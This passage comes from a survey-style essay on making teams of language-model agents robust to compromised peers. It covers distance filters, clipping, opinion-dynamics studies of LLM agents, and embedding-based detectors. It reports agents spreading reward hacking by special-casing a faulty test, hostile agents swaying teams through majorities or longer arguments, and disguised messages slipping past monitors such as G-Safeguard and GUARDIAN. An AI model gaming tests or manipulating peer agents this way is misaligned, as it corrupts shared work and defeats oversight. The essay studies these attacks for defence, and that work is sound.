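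A shrinking bound can become too small before the honest agents have agreed. The team whose guesses ranged from 100 to 690 disks needs five rounds to agree at ε = 0.20. After the first round, two neighbouring guesses are still 180 disks apart. If the bound has fallen below 0.18 by then, the team splits permanently. The bound therefore has to shrink more slowly than the honest agents converge, but the designer does not know in advance how fast that will be.

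Later results for BALANCE are mixed. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) found that it did better than two rivals, and attributes this to the rivals' need for an exact count of hostile neighbours. But in *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026), where attackers also lied about the network's links and honest computers had dissimilar data, the accuracy of BALANCE fell to 54% with 40% attackers and to 15% with 60%. Computers that trained alone stayed near 92%. On a second dataset, the accuracy of BALANCE was close to chance at every share of attackers. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) reports that a defence's apparent strength can depend heavily on which computers the attacker controls.

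Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Before You Fetch*, reduced the amount of data the BALANCE filter downloads by comparing short numerical summaries of the models first and downloading only the models that pass. An attacker who knows how the summary works can build a harmful model with a harmless-looking summary, so each computer also checks the full model before using it. A filter for language-model agents that compares only the number in a message has a similar weakness, because it doesn't check the text.

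### Clipping

A receiver that rejects distant messages also loses information from honest senders. He and colleagues avoid this by clipping, in which the receiver moves a distant value to the edge of the receiver's confidence radius and then averages it as usual. With a radius of 0.2, an agent at 0.45 treats a message of 0.95 as 0.65.

Clipping never cuts a link between honest agents. In the jar example with a radius of 0.13, agent D no longer stays alone at 560 disks. It counts A, B and C as 430 each and E as 690, so it moves to 508 and keeps approaching the others in later rounds.

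E's message also now counts in every round. With the four honest agents from the earlier table, a radius of 0.2 and E fixed at 0.95, the honest average rises by 0.04 a round until the agents come within range of E. After ten rounds it is 0.86, compared with 0.49 under the distance filter. An attacker facing a clipping filter doesn't need to estimate ε or stay just inside it, because clipping turns any extreme value into the most effective one.

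A fixed radius is therefore a poor choice, and the theorem of He and colleagues instead sets the radius according to how much the honest agents disagree. Let ρ be the honest agents' typical distance from their average, δ the largest share of weight that any of them gives to hostile peers, and c a constant. With a suitable radius, one round moves the honest average by at most about c√δ · ρ. As the honest agents converge, ρ shrinks, and so does the attacker's influence. If they already agree, the radius can be zero. The theorem also guarantees that disagreement falls if the honest agents are well enough connected relative to δ.

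That radius is difficult to compute because, as *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) points out, the 2022 formula requires knowing who the attackers are. Two later papers offer ways around this requirement.

*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) replaces the unknown radius with an assumed maximum weight for hostile neighbours, which is closer to what a trimming filter requires. It extends the one-third limit on compromised agents to sparse networks and proves that the total shift of the honest average, over any number of rounds, stays below a multiple of the honest agents' initial spread. The shift still builds up from round to round, so several rounds together may leave the honest agents farther from their original average than they started, even though a single round always brings them closer to it.

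Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout*, combine clipping with random interruptions of links to suspicious peers. They prove that clipping among honest agents leaves the honest average unchanged if links have equal weight in both directions. When clipping reduces agent j's pull on agent i, it also reduces agent i's pull on agent j by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the two changes cancel. Only hostile messages can then shift the average. The Hegselmann-Krause rule lacks this property, as the jar example showed.

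### Medians and trust weights

For answers that are lists of numbers, the geometric median is an alternative to trimming. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the answers received, and for single numbers it is the ordinary median. In the four-agent example it is 0.50, whether E states 0.95 or 0.64. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) uses the geometric median to combine the scores that several evaluators give to an answer. The combined score remains reliable as long as most evaluators are honest.

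Agents can also judge the sender instead of the value it sends. In *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions* (Aydın, Akgün and colleagues, 2024), robots collect evidence about each neighbour over time, for example from the physical properties of its radio signal. They can eventually exclude even an attacker that misbehaves only occasionally. Early judgments are unreliable, so in *The Role of Confidence for Trust-based Resilient Consensus* (Ballotta and Yemini, 2024), agents hold on to their starting values at first and rely more on trusted neighbours later. A team of AI agents would need a comparable source of evidence that the attacker cannot control.

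### What carries over to bounded confidence

Guarantees that depend on a small radius require honest agents to start close together. In the default BALANCE experiments, all computers start from the same model, although the filter also worked in a test with different starting models. For their clipping theorem, He and colleagues assume a known limit on how far apart the honest agents start. Dezhboro and colleagues also assume a suitable start, along with a large enough radius, to show that honest messages will probably pass unclipped. Language-model agents that answer a question independently have no common starting point.

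BALANCE and clipping both require the honest agents to be connected once the attackers are removed. This is enough for clipping, because clipping keeps every link between honest agents. A distance filter needs the stronger condition that honest agents are still connected after it drops the messages it considers too distant. Nobody can check that condition from the network alone, because it depends on the agents' opinions in each round.

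One repair is to limit how many messages the filter may drop. Fang and colleagues describe an earlier rule, UBAR, whose first step ranks neighbours by distance and discards a fixed share, starting with the farthest. If each agent in the jar example drops only the farthest message, all four drop E's 900, D stays in contact, and the four agree on 410 in one round. After that, E's message is the farthest whenever it differs from theirs, so E cannot start a drift either.

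However, this rule does not guarantee validity. If the honest agents hold 0.40, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.60 and E states 0.79, the three at 0.60 drop the honest 0.40 and keep E's message, which is slightly closer. They move to 0.65, outside the honest agents' range. The designer also has to know how many agents may be compromised, which the original distance filter did not require.

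## How language-model agents respond to their peers

The thresholds, drift rates and guarantees so far assume that an honest agent moves to an average of the messages it accepts, but a language model may not. Researchers have tested this by recording the opinions of groups of agents over many rounds and checking which formula fits best. If models already discounted opinions far from their own, a designer would get some of the protection without a filter, along with some of the fragmentation. If they averaged what they read, the figures for ε would apply to them.

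### Whether models discount distant opinions

Most of the evidence suggests that language-model agents don't filter their peers' opinions by bounded confidence. In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, Cau and Pansanella (2025) had agents debate over many rounds and found "neither bounded confidence nor indiscriminate agreement". Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in an earlier version of the work, *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*. Groups of 140 agents, running on either Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B, discussed whether a ship is still the same ship after every part has been replaced. Each agent held one of seven opinions on a statement, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. At each step, one agent argued for its view, and another accepted, rejected or ignored the argument and changed its own opinion by at most one point.

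Mistral agents accepted an argument more often the more strongly the speaker agreed with the statement, whatever the listener's own opinion was. Llama agents accepted almost any opinion at high rates. Neither pattern fits bounded confidence, under which acceptance would fall as the gap between the two agents' opinions grew. When opinions started evenly spread, both models' groups ended up agreeing with the statement, whether the statement was that the ship is the same or that it is not.

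In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) tested a gradual version of the rule. Networks of 30 agents, running on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, discussed climate change, vaccines and gun control, and the researchers fitted eight formulas to the opinions in their posts. In three of the formulas, a peer's weight shrank exponentially with the distance between its opinion and the receiver's. This discount changed the prediction error by at most a few percent. The error was nearly the same for weak and strong discounts, so these data show that any discount makes little difference to the outcome, but not how strong it is.

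In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) tested six commercial models and found that GPT-4.1 agents showed the strongest preference for peers with similar opinions when they could choose whom to read. Groups of ten agents debated subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds and answered a six-item survey after each round. When every agent read all the others, five of the models had a clear best-fitting formula for how opinions changed, and it was never bounded confidence. In another condition, each agent named the peers it took seriously, based only on what they had written, and read only those. The peers that GPT-4.1 agents dropped were, on average, about a quarter of the scale farther from them in opinion than those they kept. The difference was about a sixth of the scale for Claude Sonnet 5, smaller for Gemini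 3.7 Flash, and close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

GPT-4.1's preference also kept its groups divided. The standard deviation of opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.47 to 0.34 when agents read everyone but only to 0.44 when they chose their peers. Agents can also separate by choosing whom to write to. *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* studies agents that decide whether to contact someone they know or a stranger.

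### Agreement on the model's own view

Groups of language models usually converge, but plain averaging predicts their final opinion poorly. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) ran groups of 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents for 80 rounds on eight topics, including bitcoin, veganism and remote work. The instructions told each agent how much weight to give itself and its neighbours, so the researchers could use DeGroot averaging to calculate a specific prediction for every run. A separate model scored each statement, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

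Over 315 runs, the final spread of opinions within a group averaged 0.083, so agents ended up close to agreement. But their final opinions typically differed from the DeGroot prediction by 0.32, nearly a third of the scale. When opinions were sorted into for, neutral and against, the prediction was right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. In another 150 runs, almost all agents started on the same side. Groups that started against bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that started in favour could end up against it. On veganism, the bias was towards being in favour.

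Averaging did predict how quickly the agents converged. If each of 20 agents gives its own opinion a weight of 80% and divides the rest equally among the others, their disagreement should halve about every three rounds. On networks with different links and weights, the measured halving times were close to the calculated ones.

*Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* reports a similar pattern for pairs of agents, which typically moved toward a point that depended on the topic. They moved mostly in the first round, and agents farther from that point moved more. The exception was Grok, whose agents hardly came closer together.

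Agents can converge without influencing one another. As a control, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues had agents answer the survey for 20 rounds without discussion. The spread among Claude Opus 5 agents still fell from 0.47 to 0.14, about as far as with discussion, while the spread among GPT-4.1 agents rose to 0.60. Peers mattered more when the instructions gave agents strongly committed roles, such as a climate scientist or the head of a taxpayers' union. Every agent in these roles stayed on its assigned side without discussion, but when agents discussed the issues, all GPT-4.1 agents and only 60% of Claude Opus 5 agents did.

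### Attachment to a first view

The Friedkin-Johnsen model, a standard extension of DeGroot averaging, assumes that each agent keeps returning to its first view. In its simplest form, the update is

xᵢ(t+1) = φ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − φ) · (aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + …)

Here φ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the agent holds to its first opinion xᵢ(0), and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 as before. With φ = 0 this is plain averaging. The formula has the same structure as the earlier rule for agents with evidence, except that the agent's first opinion replaces the true value τ.

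Without a filter, plain averaging with equal weights eventually brings the honest agents in the jar example to E's 900 disks. With φ = 0.1 their average settles at 725, and with φ = 0.3 at 566. But the honest agents no longer agree completely. With φ = 0.3, their lowest and highest estimates remain 78 disks apart however long they talk.

Abedini and colleagues report that a version of this model closely matches how language-model teams behave across several model families and tasks, whether every agent reads every other or all communicate through a central agent. In their version, the fixed term is an "innate" belief, which may come from the language model's training, its instructions or both. They also propose a defence that adjusts how much agents trust each peer.

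Probine and colleagues found that agents had almost no attachment to their first opinions. The fitted weight of this attachment never exceeded 0.04, and adding it to plain averaging barely changed the error. Agents were all pulled toward the same opinion, which depended on the model and the topic, with a weight between 0.17 and 0.37. Including this pull reduced the error in the group's predicted average by up to 88%. For several combinations of model and topic, formulas that ignored peers best predicted some aspects of the outcome, although the fitted influence of peers was never zero.

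When a team is under attack, an agent tied to its own first answer preserves whatever it knew at the start, but an agent drawn toward its model's usual view resists the attacker only if the attacker argues against that view. If the attacker's false claim matches that view, the model's bias helps the attacker, and honest agents running on the same model all share that bias.

### Movement outside the range of opinions

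Under every averaging rule, including the Friedkin-Johnsen model, an agent's new opinion lies between the lowest and highest opinions that enter the average. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) tested this with teams of three agents that diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms. Each agent gave probabilities for its five most likely diseases, then revised them over five rounds after reading one other agent's answer. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the correct disease rose from 0.60 to 0.93, although no agent had started near 0.93.

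With Llama, some agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value in 77% of 30 runs, compared with 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b. With a margin of only 0.02, this happened in about three quarters of runs for each model, so the difference between them depends on the margin. Although Llama's agents more often showed the larger rise in confidence, its teams settled on the correct disease less often, in 43% of runs compared with 57% for each of the other models.

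Pokharel and Dantu explain these movements with an "anchor", a view that an agent never states but that pulls its answer in every round. Suppose an agent gives a disease a probability of 0.60, its peer says 0.55 and its anchor is 0.95. If the agent moves three tenths of the way toward each, it ends at 0.60 − 0.015 + 0.105 = 0.69, higher than either stated opinion. For Llama, anchors estimated from some runs helped predict other runs of the same case. They brought no clear improvement for Qwen and made predictions worse for gpt-oss, so the evidence for anchors comes mainly from Llama.

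Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters updated their confidence in a claim across 73,080 controlled trials. Each trial gave a model an earlier statement of its own confidence, usually followed by a peer's. The model's new confidence was calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of updates fell outside the range between the two opinions. Part of this was drift that also occurred without a peer. The share was 4% to 38% when counting only movements against that drift. When the two opinions were at least 0.30 apart, 5% to 24% of updates moved away from the peer.

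Averaging opinions never widens the gap between the highest and lowest, but in real groups of 12 agents that gap widened in 6% to 26% of rounds, depending on the model. Dhayalkar points out that bounded confidence cannot account for such movements, because it changes only which opinions an agent averages.

The wording of a message mattered as well as the number it contained. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on the measured updates, groups of Qwen2.5-3B agents with identical starting points ended at an average confidence of 0.30 when messages were assertive and 0.61 when they were hedged. For four of the eight models, simulated groups usually came to believe false claims, no matter how the agents were connected.

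The same simulations included stubborn agents that always stated 95% confidence. Raising their share to 10% moved the final average by at most 0.15 but often prevented agreement. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to zero. Abedini and colleagues instead describe a takeover by a single stubborn agent, but in a different setting. Dhayalkar's stubborn agents supply only a number in fixed wording, and an ordinary agent meets them only occasionally, whereas an attacker in a small team can argue its case to every agent in every round.

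### Why the studies disagree

Agents get their initial opinions in different ways across the studies, which affects how easily each study can distinguish an agent's attachment to its first answer from the model's built-in view.

| Study | Agents | Source of the first opinion | What best describes later opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yazici and colleagues | 20, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Assigned: for, neutral or against | Agreement on a value set mainly by the topic |
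| Probine and colleagues | 30, three open model families | Assigned: one of five positions | Pull toward a view set by model and topic |
| Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues | 10, six commercial models | Assigned through a short character description | Friedkin-Johnsen for three models, other rules for two, unclear for one |
| Pokharel and Dantu | 3, three open models | The agent's own answer | Hidden anchor for one model, little or no gain over simple rules for the others |
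| Dhayalkar | 2 per exchange, eight open models | Inserted as the agent's earlier statement | The model's own drift and the wording |

When agents answer a question freely, their first answers already reflect what the model tends to believe, so a pull toward the first answer is hard to distinguish from a pull toward the model's view. In gpt-oss-20b, for example, the estimated anchors were close to the first answers, so the Friedkin-Johnsen model was nearly sufficient. The two pulls are easier to tell apart when a prompt assigns an opinion the model would not normally express. In that case, Yazici and colleagues and Probine and colleagues both found that the pull toward the model's view was stronger. The innate belief in Abedini and colleagues' version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model can represent either pull, so that version's good fit conflicts less with these findings than it seems to.

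This does not explain every difference. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also assigned opinions, yet for three models the Friedkin-Johnsen formula did better than a common pull. Their character descriptions may have given agents a lasting reason to keep their first view, but Probine and colleagues also repeatedly reminded their agents of their assigned positions. The two studies used entirely different models, which may explain the difference. The best formula can also change with the topic. Claude Sonnet 5 followed a formula for moving toward the extremes on car subsidies and the Friedkin-Johnsen formula on a four-day working week. With 20 agents and 40 rounds, the best formula changed for some other models as well.

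Some disagreement comes from whether a model is used to predict single steps or final opinions. Probine and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ju and colleagues, in which the Hegselmann-Krause model fitted single steps well. Dhayalkar likewise found that plain averaging predicted single steps reasonably well, but it predicted the wrong final opinion because small errors in the same direction accumulated. These errors have less time to accumulate in a three-round debate than in an 80-round one, so a formula that fits a short debate may not hold for agents that work together for days.

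### Pressure from several hostile peers

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measured how the number of hostile peers affects one agent's final decision. That agent read answers and reasons from five peers running on the same model. The researchers instructed between zero and five of these peers to argue for a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often the deciding agent was right on questions about gender stereotypes that contained enough information to answer them.

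| Hostile peers out of five | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 83% | 95% |
| 1 | 93% | 81% | 94% |
| 2 | 91% | 65% | 91% |
| 3 | 66% | 40% | 66% |
| 4 | 50% | 27% | 32% |
| 5 | 39% | 20% | 4% |

As deciding agents, GPT-4o and Gemma lost only a few percentage points to the first two hostile peers and about 25 to the third, which gave the hostile side a majority. The same threshold appeared when OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini made the decision. These agents behaved more as if they were counting votes than averaging, since under averaging each additional hostile peer would move the deciding agent by the same amount.

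A distance filter could create a hostile majority. Suppose two of the five peers are hostile, and a tight bound removes two honest messages but neither hostile one. The hostile peers then supply two of the three remaining messages.

A single hostile peer gained influence by writing more. When its argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on the stereotype questions fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points on questions whose text contained the answer, but was hardly affected when the text left the answer open. The hostile peer's answer was equally wrong in the short and long versions, so its distance from the correct answer cannot explain the longer version's greater influence. Hostile peers running on a more capable model were also generally more persuasive.

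### How cheating spreads

Newer models can be led just as easily as the old ones in those experiments. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied programming tasks in which one of the tests was wrong. An honest agent could write correct code and fail that test, or report the fault. Cheating meant writing code that passed it, for instance by detecting the test and returning the expected answer, which the instructions forbade. Of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the shared record contained only honest work.

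Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without any mark of acceptance. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after those three rounds was 12%. In these networks the cheating did not carry over to the next problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

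Susceptibility again depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. A team of such agents might need little protection from this attack.

Contagion is a problem for a distance filter because distance depends on what the receiver and its peers currently believe. A single cheat among six submissions is unusual. If four of the six neighbours copy it, honest code becomes unusual instead, and a filter that compares each submission with the rest will start to remove the honest code. Most of the copies come from agents that no attacker controls, so removing the original cheater no longer stops the spread.

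A filter that compares messages with the receiver's own view fails in a similar way. In the jar example with ε = 0.15, suppose E states 690 disks. Only D, at 560, is close enough to read it. If D averages, it moves to 557 and stays in contact with C, which moves to 410. If D is instead persuaded and adopts 690, E is the only agent left within D's bound, and the filter from then on blocks messages from the three honest agents who could correct D.

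Marking a message as suspicious offers much less protection than withholding it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat cheated. Vaid recommends testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop the spread.

### What a filter can still control

Most models do not, on their own, ignore messages more than ε from their own position, so the software that delivers messages has to filter them. Agents also do not simply average the messages that get through, so several of the earlier results no longer hold. A hostile message within ε may move an agent further than averaging would, or even past the position stated in the message. A trimming filter can no longer guarantee that an agent stays within the range of honest agents' positions, even if every message the agent reads lies inside that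 range.

The proof that a split is permanent also fails, which can help the honest agents. Suppose one group is at 0.3 and another at 0.7, with ε = 0.2, and their shared model moves every agent 30% of the way toward 0.6 each round. Even though the groups ignore each other, the gap between them shrinks to 0.28 after one round and 0.196 after two, which is close enough for them to communicate again. The thresholds for fragmentation may therefore be too pessimistic for agents that share a model. But the model's bias is what reunites the groups, so they move closer to the truth only if that bias is correct.

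A designer can measure that pull before choosing ε. Dhayalkar suggests checking how a model's confidence in claims known to be false changes in exchanges between two agents. Repeating the check without a peer would show how much of that change occurs without any messages, and so can't be prevented by filtering them.

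## Whether distance separates hostile messages from honest disagreement

In the jar example, every message contained a number, so distance was easy to measure. Most teams of language models produce choices, explanations or code, so the designer has to decide what it means for two messages to be 0.2 apart. Whatever the measure, the filter works only if hostile messages are farther from an honest agent's view than messages from other honest agents who disagree.

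### What distance can mean

When two agents answer a multiple-choice question, the distance between their answers is 0 if they picked the same option and 1 if they didn't. Setting ε = 1 therefore lets every message through, while at any lower value each agent hears only the peers that already agree with it. Agents may still change their minds on their own, but no answer can spread from one agent to another, so the team's decision is effectively a vote.

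In this setting, a compromised agent can influence the result only through its own vote, but that vote still matters in a small team. Suppose a question has two options and each honest agent is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of five honest agents is right 84% of the time. If an attacker takes over one of the five and always votes for the wrong option, the figure falls to 65%. In a team of three, it falls from 78% to 49%.

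Intermediate values of ε matter again if each agent states how likely it thinks each option is, and the distance between two agents is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For example, one agent gives options A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and a second gives 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. They choose different options but are only 0.05 apart. A third agent gives 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, so it also chooses A, but it is 0.45 from the first. With ε set to 0.2, the first agent would keep the second agent's message despite their different choices and drop the third's, even though they both chose A.

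In practice, language models rarely spread their probabilities this way. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) asked agents for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found extreme overconfidence in every setting. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) read the probabilities directly from two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, while they debated political and social questions. After stating an answer, a model gave it a probability close to 1, and a peer's objection changed that probability by 3 percentage points or less on average. Two agents that each give 0.97 to different options are at least 0.94 apart, so the measure again shows only whether their answers are the same or different. A compromised agent can also state whatever probabilities bring it within range.

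For free text, the usual measure relies on an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that a separate model computes from a text. Training places texts with similar content close together. Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors u and v:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are 0.2 apart. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) suggest a threshold on embedding similarity as one way to decide whether agents agree on an open-ended task. They also mention counting the character edits that turn one text into the other, and measuring how far two chains of reasoning overlap. A distance filter could use any of these three measures.

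All of these distance measures can rate two messages as close because their wording is similar, even when their advice differs. "Delete the backup after the migration succeeds" and "Delete the backup before the migration succeeds" differ by one word, but following the second could destroy the only good copy of the data. "Keep the old files until the new system works" gives similar advice to the first but shares hardly any of its words. An embedding captures more than shared words, but it would probably still place the two opposite instructions very close together.

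Tone can cause the opposite error in such a measure. Qian told agents in some turns to seek common ground and in others to stress-test their peer's position. Depending on the team, agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under the friendly instruction and 10% to 19% under the hostile one. A separate model given only the text mostly confirmed these labels. Yet the agents seldom changed their chosen option. If an embedding picks up the difference in tone, two agents with the same answer can look far apart because one of them is acting as a critic.

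### Measured distances

Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, measured cosine distances between messages in teams of Llama-3.1-8B agents that answered exam questions. The average distance was 0.114 between two honest messages supporting the same answer, 0.198 between two honest messages supporting different answers, and 0.236 between an honest message and an openly hostile one. The openly hostile agent pushed for a wrong answer in a style clearly different from the other agents' short, factual messages.

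Going by these averages, a cutoff of 0.15 would drop both hostile messages and honest disagreement, so agents would read only peers that agreed with them. A cutoff of 0.21 would fall between the two and remove only the hostile messages. But honest disagreement accounts for 0.084 of the 0.122 gap between agreeing and hostile messages, and hostility adds only the remaining 0.038.

Averages also don't show how much individual messages vary. For illustration only, the next table is calculated as if the distances in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05.

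| Pair of messages | Average distance | Dropped at a cutoff of 0.15 | Dropped at a cutoff of 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, same answer | 0.114 | 24% | 3% |
| Honest, different answers | 0.198 | 83% | 41% |
| Honest and openly hostile | 0.236 | 96% | 70% |

With this much variation, the cutoff that looked safe removes 40% of honest disagreements and admits 30% of hostile messages. With a standard deviation of 0.02, a cutoff of 0.21 would remove 27% of honest disagreements and admit 10% of hostile messages. A designer would have to measure the whole distribution of distances on the team's own tasks before choosing a cutoff.

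A detector can use more than the distance between two messages. Zhang and colleagues tested two existing defences, G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN. Both compute an embedding for every message, combine it with the embeddings of the agents the sender communicates with, and remove agents or messages that look abnormal. G-Safeguard learns from labelled examples of attacks. GUARDIAN learns to reconstruct the team's communication and flags whatever it reconstructs badly. Outlier scores of this kind reached 0.94 in the first round for detecting openly hostile agents, on a measure where 1 is perfect separation.

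Even so, the defences restored only part of the lost accuracy. The undefended team answered 65.0% of questions correctly without an attack and 21.4% with an openly hostile agent. Under the same attack, G-Safeguard raised accuracy to 42.4%, recovering about half of the loss, and GUARDIAN raised it to 34.2%, recovering about three tenths. When there was no attack, the effect of using one of these defences ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 5.5 across three models and three sets of questions.

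Hostile messages that resembled honest ones largely got through both defences. A theorem in the same paper shows why some must get through. Suppose a detector accepts any message with a score of zero or more, every honest message scores at least γ, and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance. Any message within γ/L of an honest one scores at least zero and passes. With γ = 1 and L = 5, the detector accepts everything within 0.2 of any honest message, whatever that message recommends. Training on blatant attacks tends to make γ large, because a detector can separate them from honest messages without a tight boundary. A plain distance filter has the same weakness by design, with ε as the radius.

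Distance also becomes less informative as honest agents start to repeat hostile content, which happens fastest when every agent reads all the others. In fully connected teams, the attacker's answer won 48% of the time by the last round, compared with 16% in networks with a tenth of the possible links.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by using the sending model's uncertainty about its choice of words instead of distance, and removing or discounting the uncertain messages. Under open hostility, accuracy with this defence was 62.4%. The defender has to see the sender's word-by-word probabilities, which is possible for a team on one company's servers but not for an agent that an outsider runs. A hostile agent whose model is sure of a false claim would also keep its influence.

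### When the odd one out is right

A distance filter treats the agent that disagrees with everyone else as the most likely attacker, but in an honest team that agent is often right. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies answered 1,754 questions alone and then debated them for two rounds. On 686 questions the debate ended with two agents against one, and the single agent was right in 175 of these cases (25.5%). Majority voting got 74.3% of all questions right. Siding with the single agent in only those 175 cases would have raised this to 84.3%.

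The researchers then trained a small classifier, not a language model, to recognise such cases from the record of the debate. It used 22 features, including how often each agent changed its position, whether the minority brought in new arguments, and how GPT-4o rated each side's reasoning without knowing the answer. Of the classifier's changes that affected whether a result was correct, 81.2% were improvements. A language model that read the same debates and ruled on them did more harm than good. So the way an honest minority argues can help identify it, but a measure of distance between answers ignores this information.

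However, a compromised agent also holds its position through every round and keeps adding arguments, so it could leave the same traces. He, Qiao and colleagues tested their classifier only on honest teams, and it might overturn correct majorities when a hostile agent is present.

The harm from silencing one correct agent depends on how many others are right. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-4o agent the answers of four peers and varied how many were correct. The agent was right 5.6% of the time with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A filter that removed the message of a lone correct peer would therefore do little harm on average. It would do far more if it removed one of two correct messages and left the other outnumbered.

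In the debates that arose without such control, some agents were wrong and stayed wrong when they reconsidered alone. About half of them had no correct peer to learn from, and the rest had at least one. Any correct peer had chosen a different option from the wrong agent, so a filter that admits only matching answers would have blocked every correct peer's answer.

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, measured how often agents leave a wrong majority. Teams solved puzzles in which each character always tells the truth, always lies, or may do either, and they discussed one character at a time. Agents that started in a wrong majority ended with the right answer in 34.4% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.0% for GPT-5 mini, but only 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Agents that started in a correct majority ended correct more than 97% of the time. Agents rarely left a wrong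 majority, but these changes contributed more to the final score than any other kind, especially in harder puzzles. A filter that cuts off dissenters would therefore block useful corrections among the two stronger models, but few among Flash-Lite agents.

Agents that change their answer often do so before working through the argument. Batra and colleagues checked whether an agent had already settled on its new answer after reading its peers' messages but before writing any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, this was true of 65.4% of answer changes in debate, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered alone. An agent's reasoning after it reads a hostile message is therefore a weak safeguard, and a filter has to act before the agent reads the message.

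### Discussion compared with voting

The value of honest communication depends on whether discussion improves on a simple vote. Choi and colleagues compared the two on seven sets of questions with five agents, and most of the benefit of having a team came from voting. Single Qwen2.5-7B agents averaged 72.1% accuracy, and a vote on their first answers, with no discussion, reached 76.9%. When all agents read one another's answers, accuracy was 73.8% after two rounds of debate and 70.5% after five. With Llama-3.1-8B, the vote reached 72.4%, compared with 69.3% after two rounds of debate.

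The paper explains this with a model of belief. Each agent has a tally for every option, and its belief in an option is that option's share of the total. Suppose an agent's tallies are 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It reads five answers, its own included, from agents with the same belief, and adds them to its tallies. On average three of the five are right, which gives 6 out of 10, or 0.6 again. A particular debate may raise or lower the agent's belief, but the expected belief does not change, which makes the process a martingale.

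By the same arithmetic, if one of the five agents is compromised and always gives the wrong answer, an honest agent reads 2.4 right answers on average instead of 3. Its expected belief in the right answer falls to 0.54 after one round, 0.50 after two and 0.48 after three, whereas an agent that ignored everyone would stay at 0.60. In this model, listening lowers an honest agent's expected belief in the right answer when a teammate is compromised and does not raise it when the whole team is honest, so the best filter would block every message and leave the team to vote.

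Choi and colleagues tested two variants of debate that support part of this conclusion. In the first, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, so the majority ignored dissenters. Average accuracy after five rounds was 75.2%, which was higher than the 70.8% for ordinary debate but still lower than the vote. In the second, agents never changed a correct answer. This raised accuracy to 82.9%, but it requires someone to know which answers are correct. Discussion produces correct answers that voting misses, but agents need some way other than distance to recognise them.

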